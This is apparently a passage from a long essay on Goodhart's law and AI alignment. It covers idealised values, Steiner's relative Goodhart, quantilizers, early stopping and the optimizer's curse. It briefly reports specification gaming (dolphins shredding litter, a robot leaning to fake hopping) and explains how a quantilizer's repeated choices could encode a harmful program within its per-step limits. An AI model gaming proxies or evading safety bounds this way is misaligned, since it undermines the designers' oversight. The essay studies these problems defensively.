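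People might use their current attitudes to choose the method of idealisation, but they may be as divided about methods as about everything else, and could choose badly. To use their idealised attitudes, they must already have chosen a method. The idealised self's approval of the method isn't enough either, since a process that brainwashed somebody into loving paperclips could easily make them grateful for it. Carlsmith finds that every proposed check seems to need a further check. This is much like nostalgebraist's regress, with methods of reflection in place of measures.

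A defender can answer that different methods might give the same answer, or at least overlapping ones. Carlsmith takes this seriously and notes that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him whichever self is the right one. Such agreement gives people a partial ranking of outcomes, which is all that some of the theorems need.

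Where the idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith suggests treating them as advisers. The person still has to choose, and the choice partly creates the values instead of discovering them. If that is right, a proxy can't have missed the person's true objective on those matters, because the person had not yet settled on one.

### Values without a single scale

Preferences can have a good deal of structure without a utility function over whole worlds. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) criticises the assumption that a rational agent's preferences must be built up by computing a number for each complete physical description of the universe. The alternative, developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, assigns values directly to events, including ordinary ones such as "the average mark went up", without first evaluating complete worlds. An event's value must equal the average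 value of the different ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities.

Demski gives the example of a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through a world's history one day at a time could never compute the value of a world in which the agent never presses the button, because the press might always come on a later day. An agent that only has to value events needs only a probability. If it is 90% sure that it will eventually press the button, it values its prospects at 8.

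The same approach also describes the school. Suppose a parent assigns a value of 60 to a rise in marks that comes from learning and −40 to one that comes from memorising the answers. In ordinary years, 90% of rises come from learning, so "the average mark went up" is worth 50. Once the budget depends on marks, perhaps only 20% do, and the same event is worth −20. The parent's values for the two kinds of rise haven't changed, and the parent never had to assign a value to a whole world.

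The parent did need to assign numbers to events, and the numbers had to be consistent with one another. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about events than that they have a utility function, but doesn't think their expectations would obey the Jeffrey–Bolker rules exactly. A reviewer also complained that the post doesn't specify what language an agent should use to describe events, or how the agent's values should change with new evidence.

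Zhi-Xuan and colleagues depart further from utility functions. They argue that people often have *preferential gaps*, in which they neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. If they regarded the two as exactly equal, adding £100 to either option would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

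A traditional objection is that others can exploit people with such gaps. The person might swap the democracy for the secure country, and then swap that for the democracy minus £100, since neither swap leaves them with something worse than what they had just before it. They would end up with what they started with, minus £100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following recent work in decision theory, that the person only has to refuse anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the democracy, they should not accept it back minus £100. So a person can have gaps without being irrational, and experiments suggest that many people have them.

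They also argue that preferences are not the most basic thing about what people value, and propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by separate concepts, such as freedom and security, then weighs these judgments against one another as far as possible, and then acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. Using a utility function means assuming that the weighing always succeeds.

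This limits what a proxy can be said to miss. Parents can still call some losses bad without an exchange rate between curiosity and arithmetic, as Neth's Actual Balance allows. But if a school's pupils lose some curiosity and gain a great deal of arithmetic, the parents' values may not settle whether the school is better or worse. A critic who then insists that it is worse is claiming more than those values support.

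Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences as a whole. Parents who could never agree on the ideal education might still agree that a tutor should not give students the test answers. A tutor who gives them out has failed by that norm, even if marks go up and every parent is pleased.

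## Can a proxy be judged by other proxies?

Parents who are pleased with the marks but still think the tutor did wrong are judging one account of what they want by another. Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* (2021) generalizes this kind of comparison. He argues that people have no true objective, but keeps Goodhart's law by changing the standard for a bad result. In his version, the result of pursuing one reading of a person's values is bad when it looks bad on the other reasonable readings.

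### What the dolphin trainers wanted

Steiner starts from cases where everybody can see that something went wrong. In one, trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter the dolphins removed from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard the litter and tear it up, so that a sheet of newspaper might earn ten fish instead of one. People who hear this story picture the litter, the deliveries and the fish, and conclude, without a theory of the trainers' values, that the trainers wanted a clean pool and the dolphins wanted fish.

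To explain why this conclusion comes so easily, Steiner calls a preference *competent* to the extent that it predicts someone's behaviour well relative to how complicated it is to state. One rough measure is the number of bits it saves in describing what they do, minus the number needed to state it. Suppose Priya chooses between one banana and two on a hundred occasions. Recording her choices without knowing what she likes takes 100 bits, one for each choice. If she takes two bananas 95 times, someone who expects her to do so 95% of the time can record the same choices in about 29 bits. If the preference takes 10 bits to state, it saves 61 bits overall. If she takes two only 55 times, the preference saves less than one bit, which is fewer than the 10 needed to state it.

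People can competently prefer things they never get. If Priya has had one banana a day all her life, her wish for two may still explain her complaints and her attempts to swap her apple for a second banana. Competence also differs from importance, since someone may be consistent about bananas but still unsure of a value they care about deeply.

Accurate prediction isn't enough, however, because the most accurate model of Priya might simulate her atoms and contain no wants. Steiner therefore considers only "agent-shaped" models, which describe a person as having goals and ordinary human limits. The limits matter because some sequence of movements that Priya could physically make would probably lead to a cure for cancer, and the fact that she doesn't make them doesn't mean she likes cancer. Steiner has no definition of an agent-shaped model, and *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in his series,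 lists finding such models among the unsolved problems.

That missing definition matters because, without it, the measure of competence doesn't favour the ordinary explanation of Tom's snoozing. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational model, in which Tom always does what he likes least, predicts the snoozing exactly as well and is probably simpler to describe. Only a rule about which models count as agent-shaped can exclude the anti-rational model, and that rule would be another normative assumption that we can't get from observation.

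Competent preferences can also conflict. A man may want to eat bacon and stay slim, and both wishes help to predict what he does, so any future will disappoint him in some way. But sometimes nearly all the good models agree on a preference, which Steiner then calls *one-sided*. A model in which the trainers wanted a pool full of tiny scraps would predict their behaviour much worse than one in which they wanted it clean. Programmers who train an agent to race a boat just as clearly want it to finish the race. In such cases people can say that a proxy failed without knowing anything like the trainers' complete utility function.

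Steiner also worries about cases that one-sided preferences don't cover. Suppose people rate a few thousand parties and an AI system then searches for the party plan with the highest predicted rating. It proposes something so strange that their opinions of it change with the wording of the question. They have no competent preference against this party, yet many would feel that something had gone wrong. Steiner thinks they distrust the way the system arrived at the plan. They might accept a baffling chess move from Garry Kasparov because they trust how he chooses moves.

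### Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual picture, in which a proxy falls short of fixed true values, *Absolute Goodhart*. In his replacement, *Relative Goodhart*, the proxy is one model of a person's values, and instead of true values, we judge it by other reasonable models, especially those people find obvious when they talk about what they want. Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms then become ways of making models disagree.

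Suppose an AI system is helping to run the school. It could infer the parents' wishes from the schools they apply to, from what they say in interviews, or from how they spend time with their children. Each method gives a somewhat different model of those wishes, but in ordinary years all three models lead to much the same plans.

In the regressional mechanism, a plan's high score on one model comes partly from what that model shares with the others and partly from its own quirks. If a plan scores 9 on the applications model, and 3 of those points come from a quirk, the other two models will score it closer to 6. Choosing the plan with the highest score makes it more likely that a quirk raised its score by a lot.

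The extremal mechanism pushes the world into conditions where the models' agreement has not been tested. Parents who apply to schools with good marks also praise curiosity in interviews, and at two hours of test practice a week both models predict that parents will approve. At twenty hours, the applications model might still predict satisfaction while the interviews model predicts dismay. Armstrong, in the slides *"Generalised" models*, gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. Before Yugoslavia broke up, this person could be loyal to all three causes. Afterwards, an observer who had modelled them as a Croat and one who had modelled them as a Yugoslav would have made opposite guesses about which side they would take. Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*, and Steiner describes Goodhart's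 law as model splintering for values.

The causal mechanism applies when one modelled preference depends on another. If good school reports normally follow from learning, one model may represent the parents as wanting good reports and another as wanting learning. A teacher who rewrites the reports satisfies the first preference but does nothing for the second. In the adversarial mechanism, somebody exploits the choice of model. A company selling test-practice software might discover that the system learns from satisfaction surveys and offer parents a discount for ticking "very satisfied".

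A critic can now answer the head teacher who asked what "worse" means. Drilling makes the school worse on nearly every reasonable account of what its parents want, apart from the one the head is pursuing. The critic doesn't have to claim that any of these accounts is final, so the head can't restart the regress by showing that each has flaws.

Judging a proxy by other models works well when many models disagree with one. With only two, the disagreement is mutual, as with Skalse and colleagues' hackable reward functions. For example, drilling fails by the interviews model, and art lessons fail by the applications model. Absolute Goodhart avoided this symmetry by designating one function as true. Without such a function, Steiner needs another way to decide which models should count.

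### Nine models and a meal

Steiner gives each preference a *domain of validity*, the range of situations where it makes sense to apply it, much as physicists use Newton's mechanics for cars and planets but trust it less as speeds approach that of light. He suggests finding this range by comparing many similar models of the person. Where the models broadly agree about what the person would want, the preference is valid, and the more they disagree, the less trust it deserves. They have to agree about wants as well as behaviour, because two models can predict the same actions but disagree about what the person wanted, as the explanations of Tom did.

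His example is a system that uses ten models of your taste in food to search for the best possible meal. It finds one that nine models score at 2 out of 10 and the tenth scores at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8 and the median is 2, so whether you get this meal depends on how the system combines the scores.

The menu now has two more meals. One is an ordinary dinner that scores 8 on all ten models. The other is a pork stew for someone who grew up loving pork but has made a religious vow to give it up. The stew scores 9 on the nine models built from watching what this person enjoys, and −1,000 on the tenth, which takes the vow into account.

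| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary dinner | Pork stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 8 | −91.9 |
| Median | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 8 | −1,000 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 | −394.6 |

The average selects the strange meal and the median selects the stew. The last two rules select the ordinary dinner, and they are close to Steiner's recommendation to give pessimistic models more weight than optimistic ones or to subtract a penalty for disagreement. The median avoids the strange meal only because it ignores any single outlying score, including one that accounts for a vow.

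Averaging makes sense if exactly one of the ten models is true and each is equally likely to be true. The strange meal then has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000, and the average, 101.8, is its expected value. Armstrong's robot settled on the left square for the same reason.

Steiner rejects averaging because he thinks no model is the true one. Even if you knew the exact state of your brain, the ten models might still disagree, because they are ten ways of describing the same brain. There is then no fact about which model is true, so the 10% is not a probability of anything and the argument for averaging fails. *Goodhart: Endgame* adds that the strange situations where the models disagree contain no indescribably wonderful world. Steiner thinks people in those situations would find that the idea of their having preferences no longer works.

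But this only removes the case for averaging and doesn't establish any other rule. Someone who believes in one true model doesn't have to eat the strange meal either. A score of 1,000 on a scale that stops at 10 suggests that the model is broken, and if its probability of being true is below about 0.6%, the ordinary dinner has the higher expected value. Steiner says it makes no sense to talk about domains of validity if there is one true model of a person and we merely don't know which it is. That seems too strong, because it is ordinary statistical caution to distrust a model far from the data it came from. His view allows a stronger caution, which would apply whatever the probabilities were.

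A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, since the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner is mainly concerned with a narrower set of situations, those that someone picked because they make his judgments erratic. He wouldn't trust his own judgment of these. A new vaccine may be unfamiliar, but nobody found it by searching for whatever models of human taste disagree about most.

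### Who chooses the models?

To judge one reading of the parents' values by the other reasonable readings, somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable. Steiner sometimes pictures about ten thousand partial models of a person, most of them overlapping, so counting votes won't settle the judgment. An engineer who produced nine slight variations on the applications model could outvote the other two methods nine to two.

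Steiner answers that people's own *meta-preferences* should decide. These are preferences about how one's preferences should be inferred, weighed or reconciled. Maria expresses one when she calls her evening cigarette an addiction and asks others not to treat it as something she wants. Steiner likes both dancing and the taste of sugar. His preference for dancing belongs to a model that describes his day in large chunks, such as taking the bus or playing a game, while his preference for sugar belongs to one that describes momentary sensations. He finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar all day. A system that concluded he should would have combined two accurate models in a way he rejects.

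Some failures show up only at this level. Steiner imagines an AI system that, whenever people's moral intuitions seem evenly balanced, picks the answer that leads to more paperclips. Each decision might be defensible on its own, since the considerations really were balanced. People would still object to the pattern, because they have views about how someone should break a tie.

To learn these meta-preferences, a system must already have some method of inferring what people want, and it then revises that method using what it learns. Steiner accepts that this is self-referential. He thinks people can expect an AI system to reason about them in a particular way without giving a deep justification. The system also has to begin somewhere, because even the decision to learn human values rather than evolution's is a choice of this kind.

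The circle does harm if the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a system has to decide how much weight to give Maria's words, with the rest going to her behaviour. From her words alone, it would infer that she wants her words to get 80% of the weight. From her behaviour alone, such as how often she lets a friend hold her cigarettes, it would infer 40%. The system averages these two answers using its current weights, then repeats the process with the new weights. If it starts by trusting only her behaviour, the weight on her words moves to 40%, then 56%, then about 62%. If it starts by trusting only her words, that weight moves to 80%, then 72%, then about 69%. Both sequences approach two-thirds, so the starting point stops mattering.

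Now suppose her words imply that only words should count, and her behaviour implies that only behaviour should. A system that starts with either one will stay with it. Each method passes its own test, and so would a 50–50 mixture of the two. The system's conclusion therefore just repeats whatever its designers chose at the start. Carlsmith found a similar weakness in idealised selves who approve of the process that made them.

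Steiner's circle is fairly harmless where different sensible starting points lead to nearly the same result, which engineers could test by trying several. Where the results differ, his answer gives no reason to prefer one over another. Steiner acknowledges that the result depends on the starting point and wants to understand the process better. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob illustrates another danger. A system that influences people could change their meta-preferences until they endorsed its way of modelling them, and their endorsement would then be a bad reason to accept it.

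### Inner conflicts and different scales

One commenter suggested to Steiner that nearly everything in his account could be said without the word "model". On this wording, people have many preferences, which often conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would kill one person and save five, a person has one preference against killing and another for saving lives. Steiner was happy with this wording but resisted the idea that the preferences behave like little agents inside a person. His wish to save people and his wish not to kill them don't bargain with each other, for example by trading a period of pulling the lever one way for a later period of pulling it the other way. Even a thermostat can be usefully described in several ways, and those descriptions don't negotiate with each other.

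The commenter's version is easier to recognise from ordinary life, and it works just as well for many of Steiner's examples. But the two versions differ over where a conflict comes from. Maria struggles over cigarettes whether or not anyone is modelling her. The disagreement between the rational and anti-rational explanations of Tom exists only among observers, since no part of Tom is trying to do what he likes least. Someone who speaks of inner conflicts can dismiss the anti-rational Tom for that reason, but excluding him by speaking only of models requires the missing definition of "agent-shaped".

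On either version, the conflicting values need a common scale. The ten food models all gave scores out of 10, but the model that gave 1,000 might use a larger unit. If it scores an ordinary dinner at 4,000, all ten models rate the strange meal as poor and the disagreement disappears. Neth notes that when the features of the world include different people's well-being, using a single utility function assumes a solution to the problem of comparing well-being between people. He sees similar problems in combining different dimensions of value. Steiner raises the difficulty within a single person, where a model built from sensations has to be weighed against one built from days.

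Using only rankings avoids the need for a common unit, but the majority ranking can be circular. Suppose one model ranks soup above curry above salad, a second ranks curry above salad above soup, and a third ranks salad above soup above curry. Two of the three models then rank soup above curry, two rank curry above salad, and two rank salad above soup. Arrow's theorem, which Manheim used against the idea that groups have coherent goals, applies to a committee of models as much as to a committee of people.

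Models can also differ in their concepts, so that what one describes has no counterpart in another. Steiner considers comparison across such differences an open problem. Economists have practical ways of handling a similar problem. *Multi-Model Reasoning in Economics* (Jhun, 2023) describes how modellers at the Bank of England sometimes adjust an idealised model until it reproduces another model's results, which it could not do by itself. They don't add further causes to make the model more realistic. One imperfect model is used to correct another, but the economists have to judge which to trust on the point at issue. They will also see later what output and prices actually did, whereas on Steiner's view no one will ever have a figure for what Maria truly wanted.

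### Thermometers before temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved thermometers for a long time without a known true value to check them against. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer whose liquid expands evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what temperature the mixture should be. His calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could confirm without a trustworthy thermometer.

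The first standard for temperature was touch. People accepted early thermometers because the liquid usually rose when things felt hotter, but they later trusted thermometers over touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermometer reading stays the same. It was reasonable to believe the thermometer, even though people had first trusted it because it usually agreed with touch.

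In the 1840s, the French scientist Victor Regnault found a way to judge types of thermometer without first knowing the true temperature of anything. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type must at least agree with each other in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, sometimes by several degrees. Air thermometers did much better, even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

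This is a good precedent for Steiner. Scientists began with a standard they knew to be faulty, used it to choose a better one, and then used the better one to correct the first. This circularity was harmless because an instrument could fail a test that its makers expected it to pass. Models of a person can fail in this way too. Suppose a system relies on what Maria says when she is calm, and she calmly tells it that she only says what her doctor wants to hear. The system's own method then gives it a reason to rely less on her calm statements.

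The thermometer precedent is a weaker guide to what agreement between proxies proves. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that defined temperature independently of any particular substance, and air thermometers turned out to match that definition closely. If Steiner is right, there is no such theory of Maria's true values to find. Models of her may also agree because they are all missing the same information. Ten food models trained on supermarket receipts might agree about her dinners because they all omit the meals she eats with friends.

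The more serious difference is that a thermometer reading is not normally a target that anyone games. Mercury expands by the same amount whatever the experimenter hopes, and nothing in Regnault's experiments selected for temperatures at which his instruments were wrong. Suppose instead that a city pays a landlord according to the average reading of ten thermometers in a cold building. He can raise the average by holding a match under one of them. If the city switches to the median, he can still cheat, but he will need to heat five.

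A system that maximises a combined score from ten models of a person is in the landlord's position. The combined score is one number, and so another proxy, and the system will find any outcomes where enough of the models go wrong together. Models left out of the score can still reveal the problem, as a visitor who feels cold can in the landlord's building. They stop being a useful check once the designers add them to the score.

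## Can caution be justified without saying what the true objective is?

Someone who advises caution with proxies may not need to state the true objective, V, or decide which models of a person should count, if a weaker judgment is enough. A driver in fog, for example, slows down without knowing what is ahead, because she knows that a crash would be bad. Several arguments take this form, and they rely on very different judgments.

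### If proxies fail in the best case

The commenter who told Steiner that warnings about AI don't need V to exist was arguing from the best case, in which people do have a V. If designers can't match a V that exists, they certainly can't match one that doesn't. This is sound reasoning about a search, since divers who can't find a real wreck won't find an imaginary one either.

But it doesn't follow that people will be worse off, which was the warning. Theorems may prove that maximising marks leaves parents who have a V with less of it, but that isn't true of parents who have no V.

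We can repair the argument by applying the theorems to every reasonable way of completing the parents' values. The school with tested skills x and off-test skills y starts at (3, 3) and ends at about (4.25, 0) if it maximises marks. Suppose the parents have no settled exchange rate between the two skills, and will say only that a point of x counts for between half and twice as much as a point of y. If x counts half as much, maximising marks takes the weighted total from 4.5 to about 2.1. If the two count equally, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, and if x counts double, it falls from 9 to about 8.5. The result is worse at every exchange rate the parents would accept, and remains worse as long as a point of x counts for less than about 2.4 points of y. The parents can therefore call it worse without treating any of these weighted totals as their true objective.

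This repair works for "worse than now", but less well for "worse than it could have been". The best school differs from one exchange rate to another, so every school falls short of the best at some rate. Falling short counts against a school only if another available school is better at every rate. Somebody also has to choose the range of rates, and this range excludes the view that off-test skills do harm.

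Consistent preferences alone give no reason for caution. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. For example, a person who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. Perhaps, then, people could obey the axioms without ever writing down a proxy. Neth replies that the axioms don't restrict what the function is, so an AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone.

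### Drawing from the top few per cent

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, found a way to limit harm under a wide range of objectives at once. Taylor's method, the *quantilizer*, starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

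Suppose that one in a thousand of the plans a head teacher would ordinarily consider involves stealing the test answers, and that the rest do no harm. If stealing does 1 unit of harm, ordinary planning does 0.001 units on average. Stolen answers produce the best marks, so a maximiser will steal them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of plans. Even if every plan to steal is in that 1%, they make up only a tenth of it, so the average harm is at most 0.1 units.

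The same bound holds for any cost that is never negative. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) its cost. The quantilizer never picks actions outside the top fraction, and it multiplies the probabilities of those inside by at most 1/q. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action, and adding up the costs gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

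This proof holds whatever the cost measures, whether that is harm according to one parent's V, harm according to another's, or the number of broken windows. It gives Armstrong's mirror-image objective the same protection.

A quantilizer also gets the highest average proxy score of any rule with this guarantee. If a rule gave some action a probability above D(a)/q, it would break the bound when the cost was zero for every other action. A safe rule must therefore keep each action's probability within that limit. To score as high as possible, it should give actions the maximum probability allowed, starting with the best-scoring, until the probabilities add up to one. This is what a quantilizer does.

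The head does need to know that ordinary plans do little harm. When q is 0.01, the bound is 100 times their average harm, so an average harm of 0.05 would give a useless bound of 5. Deciding that ordinary plans do little harm is still a judgment about good and bad, but parents can judge the kind of plans people already make much better than a strange plan nobody has tried.

Choosing q requires further assumptions. Suppose that the proxy scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy never understates a plan's value but overstates it by 0.001 on average. The guaranteed value is then the quantilizer's average score minus 0.001/q.

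| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest average overstatement | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The top 1% has the best guarantee of these four. To fill in the table, the head has to say how many marks would make up for a given harm. Someone who can't do that could still pick q by deciding how large a rise in the risk of harm to accept.

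The assumption that the proxy never understates value also matters. Suppose half of the ordinary plans are 1,000 points better than their marks and the other half are 1,000 points worse. The errors average zero, so the proxy looks accurate on average. But if the worse half gets slightly higher marks, a quantilizer will choose only from that half. The bound on costs still holds, but the average cost of ordinary planning is 500 points when the better plans no longer offset the worse ones.

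Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what can be guaranteed in such cases. If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. If it can understate value without limit but overstates it by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, never from a quantilizer in between. *When to use quantilization* argues that fixed limits are unrealistic for a fully general task, because an AI system's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms.

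Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent trained on the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

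The protection also weakens over repeated decisions. A system that draws twice from the top eighth of its options can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as before. Suppose a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs them as a program. If the trading system can make each choice up to twice as likely, it can make every choice certain. It can therefore write any million-bit program, including a harmful one, while staying within the limit on each choice.

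Building a quantilizer is easy when q is fairly large, since one can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution and pick at random among the best ten. This sampling becomes too slow when q is tiny, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues protect a narrower range of objectives by stopping training early. They represent a policy as a point, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and a reward function as the direction in which its reward rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is zero, the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

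Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises too. But the policy soon reaches a limit, because it can't take any action less than zero percent of the time. Training must then follow the boundary of what is possible, which turns it away from the proxy's direction. After a few such turns, it may be reducing the true reward.

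Suppose the designer is sure that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most 30°. If training is moving in a direction 50° away from the proxy's, it is at most 80° away from the true reward's, so the true reward must still be rising. Once training moves more than 60° away from the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's could exceed 90°, and the true reward might fall. The designer can detect this risk using only the proxy, because at 60° a step gains half as much proxy reward as a step of the same size straight in the proxy's direction. In general, the rule is to stop when this ratio drops below the sine of the largest angle the designer considers possible.

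Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same simulated worlds where they had found a decline in 19.3% of experiments, and it prevented every decline. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

The rule gives up possible gains because it protects against the worst case. Just past the stopping point, one function in the permitted range would start to fall while most of the others kept rising. The range is symmetrical around the proxy, so an agent that averaged over it would keep optimizing the proxy, for the same reason as in Armstrong's symmetry argument. The designer can use the rule without knowing V, but has to care more about avoiding a fall than about missing a gain. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

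They suggest estimating the angle from experts' judgments of the true reward, or from the way the proxy was learned. In their simulations, they knew the angle because they had generated both functions themselves. If the real angle is larger than the designer believed, the rule may do no better than ordinary training in the worst case. For people with no V, the angle could describe how far reasonable readings of their values lie from the proxy, and the guarantee would cover each of those readings. But someone would first have to decide which readings are reasonable.

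### When the best option disappoints

People can sometimes discover from the proxy alone that they should have been more careful. Suppose the head tries 100 new textbooks, each in one class, and measures the change in the average mark. None of the books makes any difference, but the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one mark. The best-looking book will seem to add about 2.5 marks. When the whole school uses it the next year, the average mark stays the same.

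This is the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options and the same amount of luck, the winner looks 0.85 too good on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For neighbouring options one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) raises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54, and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. At three units apart, the average overestimate is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

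So the disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, which is also when a wrong choice does no harm. The head who adopted the winning textbook expected too much of it, but no other book would have been better.

The remedy is to discount the estimates, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". Let s be the standard deviation of the real differences between books, and e the standard deviation of the luck in a trial. In the simplest case, where an average book adds nothing, the head should multiply each estimate by s²/(s² + e²). If s and e are both one mark, this halves every estimate and leaves the same book ranked first.

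The choice can change if some trials are more reliable than others. Suppose book A gained 3 marks in one small class, with an e of 2, and book B gained 2 marks across several classes, with an e of 0.5. If s is 1, A's estimate shrinks to 0.6 and B's only to 1.6, so the head should choose B. The school's current textbook has years of results behind it and needs hardly any discount, so correcting for the curse favours keeping it unless a new book looks considerably better.

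The head can estimate s from the trials themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post revisiting Smith and Winkler's paper, identifies the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. If the 100 results have a standard deviation of about one mark, and luck alone would produce that much, the books probably differ very little and the head can ignore the trial.

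None of this requires V, because next year's marks are the standard. The same reasoning would work for someone who wanted to break as many windows as possible, so it can't show that marks are the wrong goal. If one of the books contained the questions from a test that the city used every year, next year's marks would confirm that it was the best. The curse is a reason for the head to expect less from the winner and to prefer reliable evidence, but the head would still choose the book with the highest discounted score.

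### Why not jump to the computed optimum?

nostalgebraist tells people to "chill out", meaning that they should avoid jumping straight to whatever option their model of the world calculates to be best. This advice is broader than discounting a few estimates. Demski likes the idea that an agent should instead make a "traversal of the intervening territory", but says that neither of them knows what this means formally.

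In an informal version of the argument, the head has data on schools with up to 5 hours of test practice a week, and a model that extends the upward trend to 20 hours. Under Armstrong's V, value rises to 10 at 10 hours and drops to 0 at 20, so jumping to 20 is a disaster. A head who adds 2 hours each year will see things get worse at 12 and can go back to 10. If the mirror-image objective V′ is correct instead, value reaches 40 at 20 hours, and the gradual head gets there later. The gradual approach does reasonably well under either objective, and the head needn't know in advance which is correct.

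The head must still be able to recognise, at twelve hours, that things have become worse. Moving gradually also matters most when mistakes are hard to undo. A head who jumped to twenty hours, saw the result after a year and returned to ten would lose only that year, though the pupils who spent it on test practice couldn't get it back. Some changes, such as dismissing all the music teachers, take much longer to reverse.

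Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion compares pursuing a fixed target to running a high-gain amplifier without a feedback circuit, which drives the output to its limit. The commenter argues that people can't state what they really want and that most of the information they have is a vague sense that something is right or fishy, so they should go carefully and check their results often.

Demski points out that machine learning already softens optimisation. Engineers train a model on a set of examples, but they want it to do well on new ones, and its score on the training set is only a proxy for that. Suppose ten points lie roughly along a straight line. A complicated enough curve will pass through all ten exactly but may swing wildly between them. A straight line will miss most of the points but usually predict the next one better. Engineers therefore use *regularisation*, which discourages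 a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

Some forms of regularisation add a penalty to the training score, such as one for large coefficients in the curve. Demski notes that this just produces another function to optimise. Other forms add no penalty. *Dropout*, for example, switches off random parts of a neural network at each training step so that the rest can't depend on them too much. This gives nostalgebraist a good example of restraint that people can defend without calling any function the true target.

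Engineers defend regularisation by its results, though. They keep some examples out of training and test the model on them, both to check that regularisation helps and to decide how much to apply, since too much makes the predictions worse. For a proxy for what people want, the closest equivalent would be people's judgments of outcomes that nobody used in building it. The head can collect such judgments after two more hours of practice. Nobody can collect them for a world no one has seen yet, and the advice to "chill out" doesn't specify how much caution to apply.

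The comparison offers a better answer to Bob, the ice cream seller who followed his model. Alice's higher profit could persuade him only if he accepted profit as the measure of success. Here he need only accept that his model may be wrong, and he can judge the results however he likes. The argument won't persuade someone who is sure of the model or who will judge the results by the proxy itself.

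### Stopping when things get worse

Neth turns the advice into a procedure called *chill optimization*. People construct the best proxy they can and start maximising it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which is to revise the proxy as the world changes, requires far more information.

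The procedure offers a weaker guarantee in return. It prevents a long decline, but Neth says that it may never reach the best outcome and can even leave people worse off than when they began, because true utility may fall immediately.

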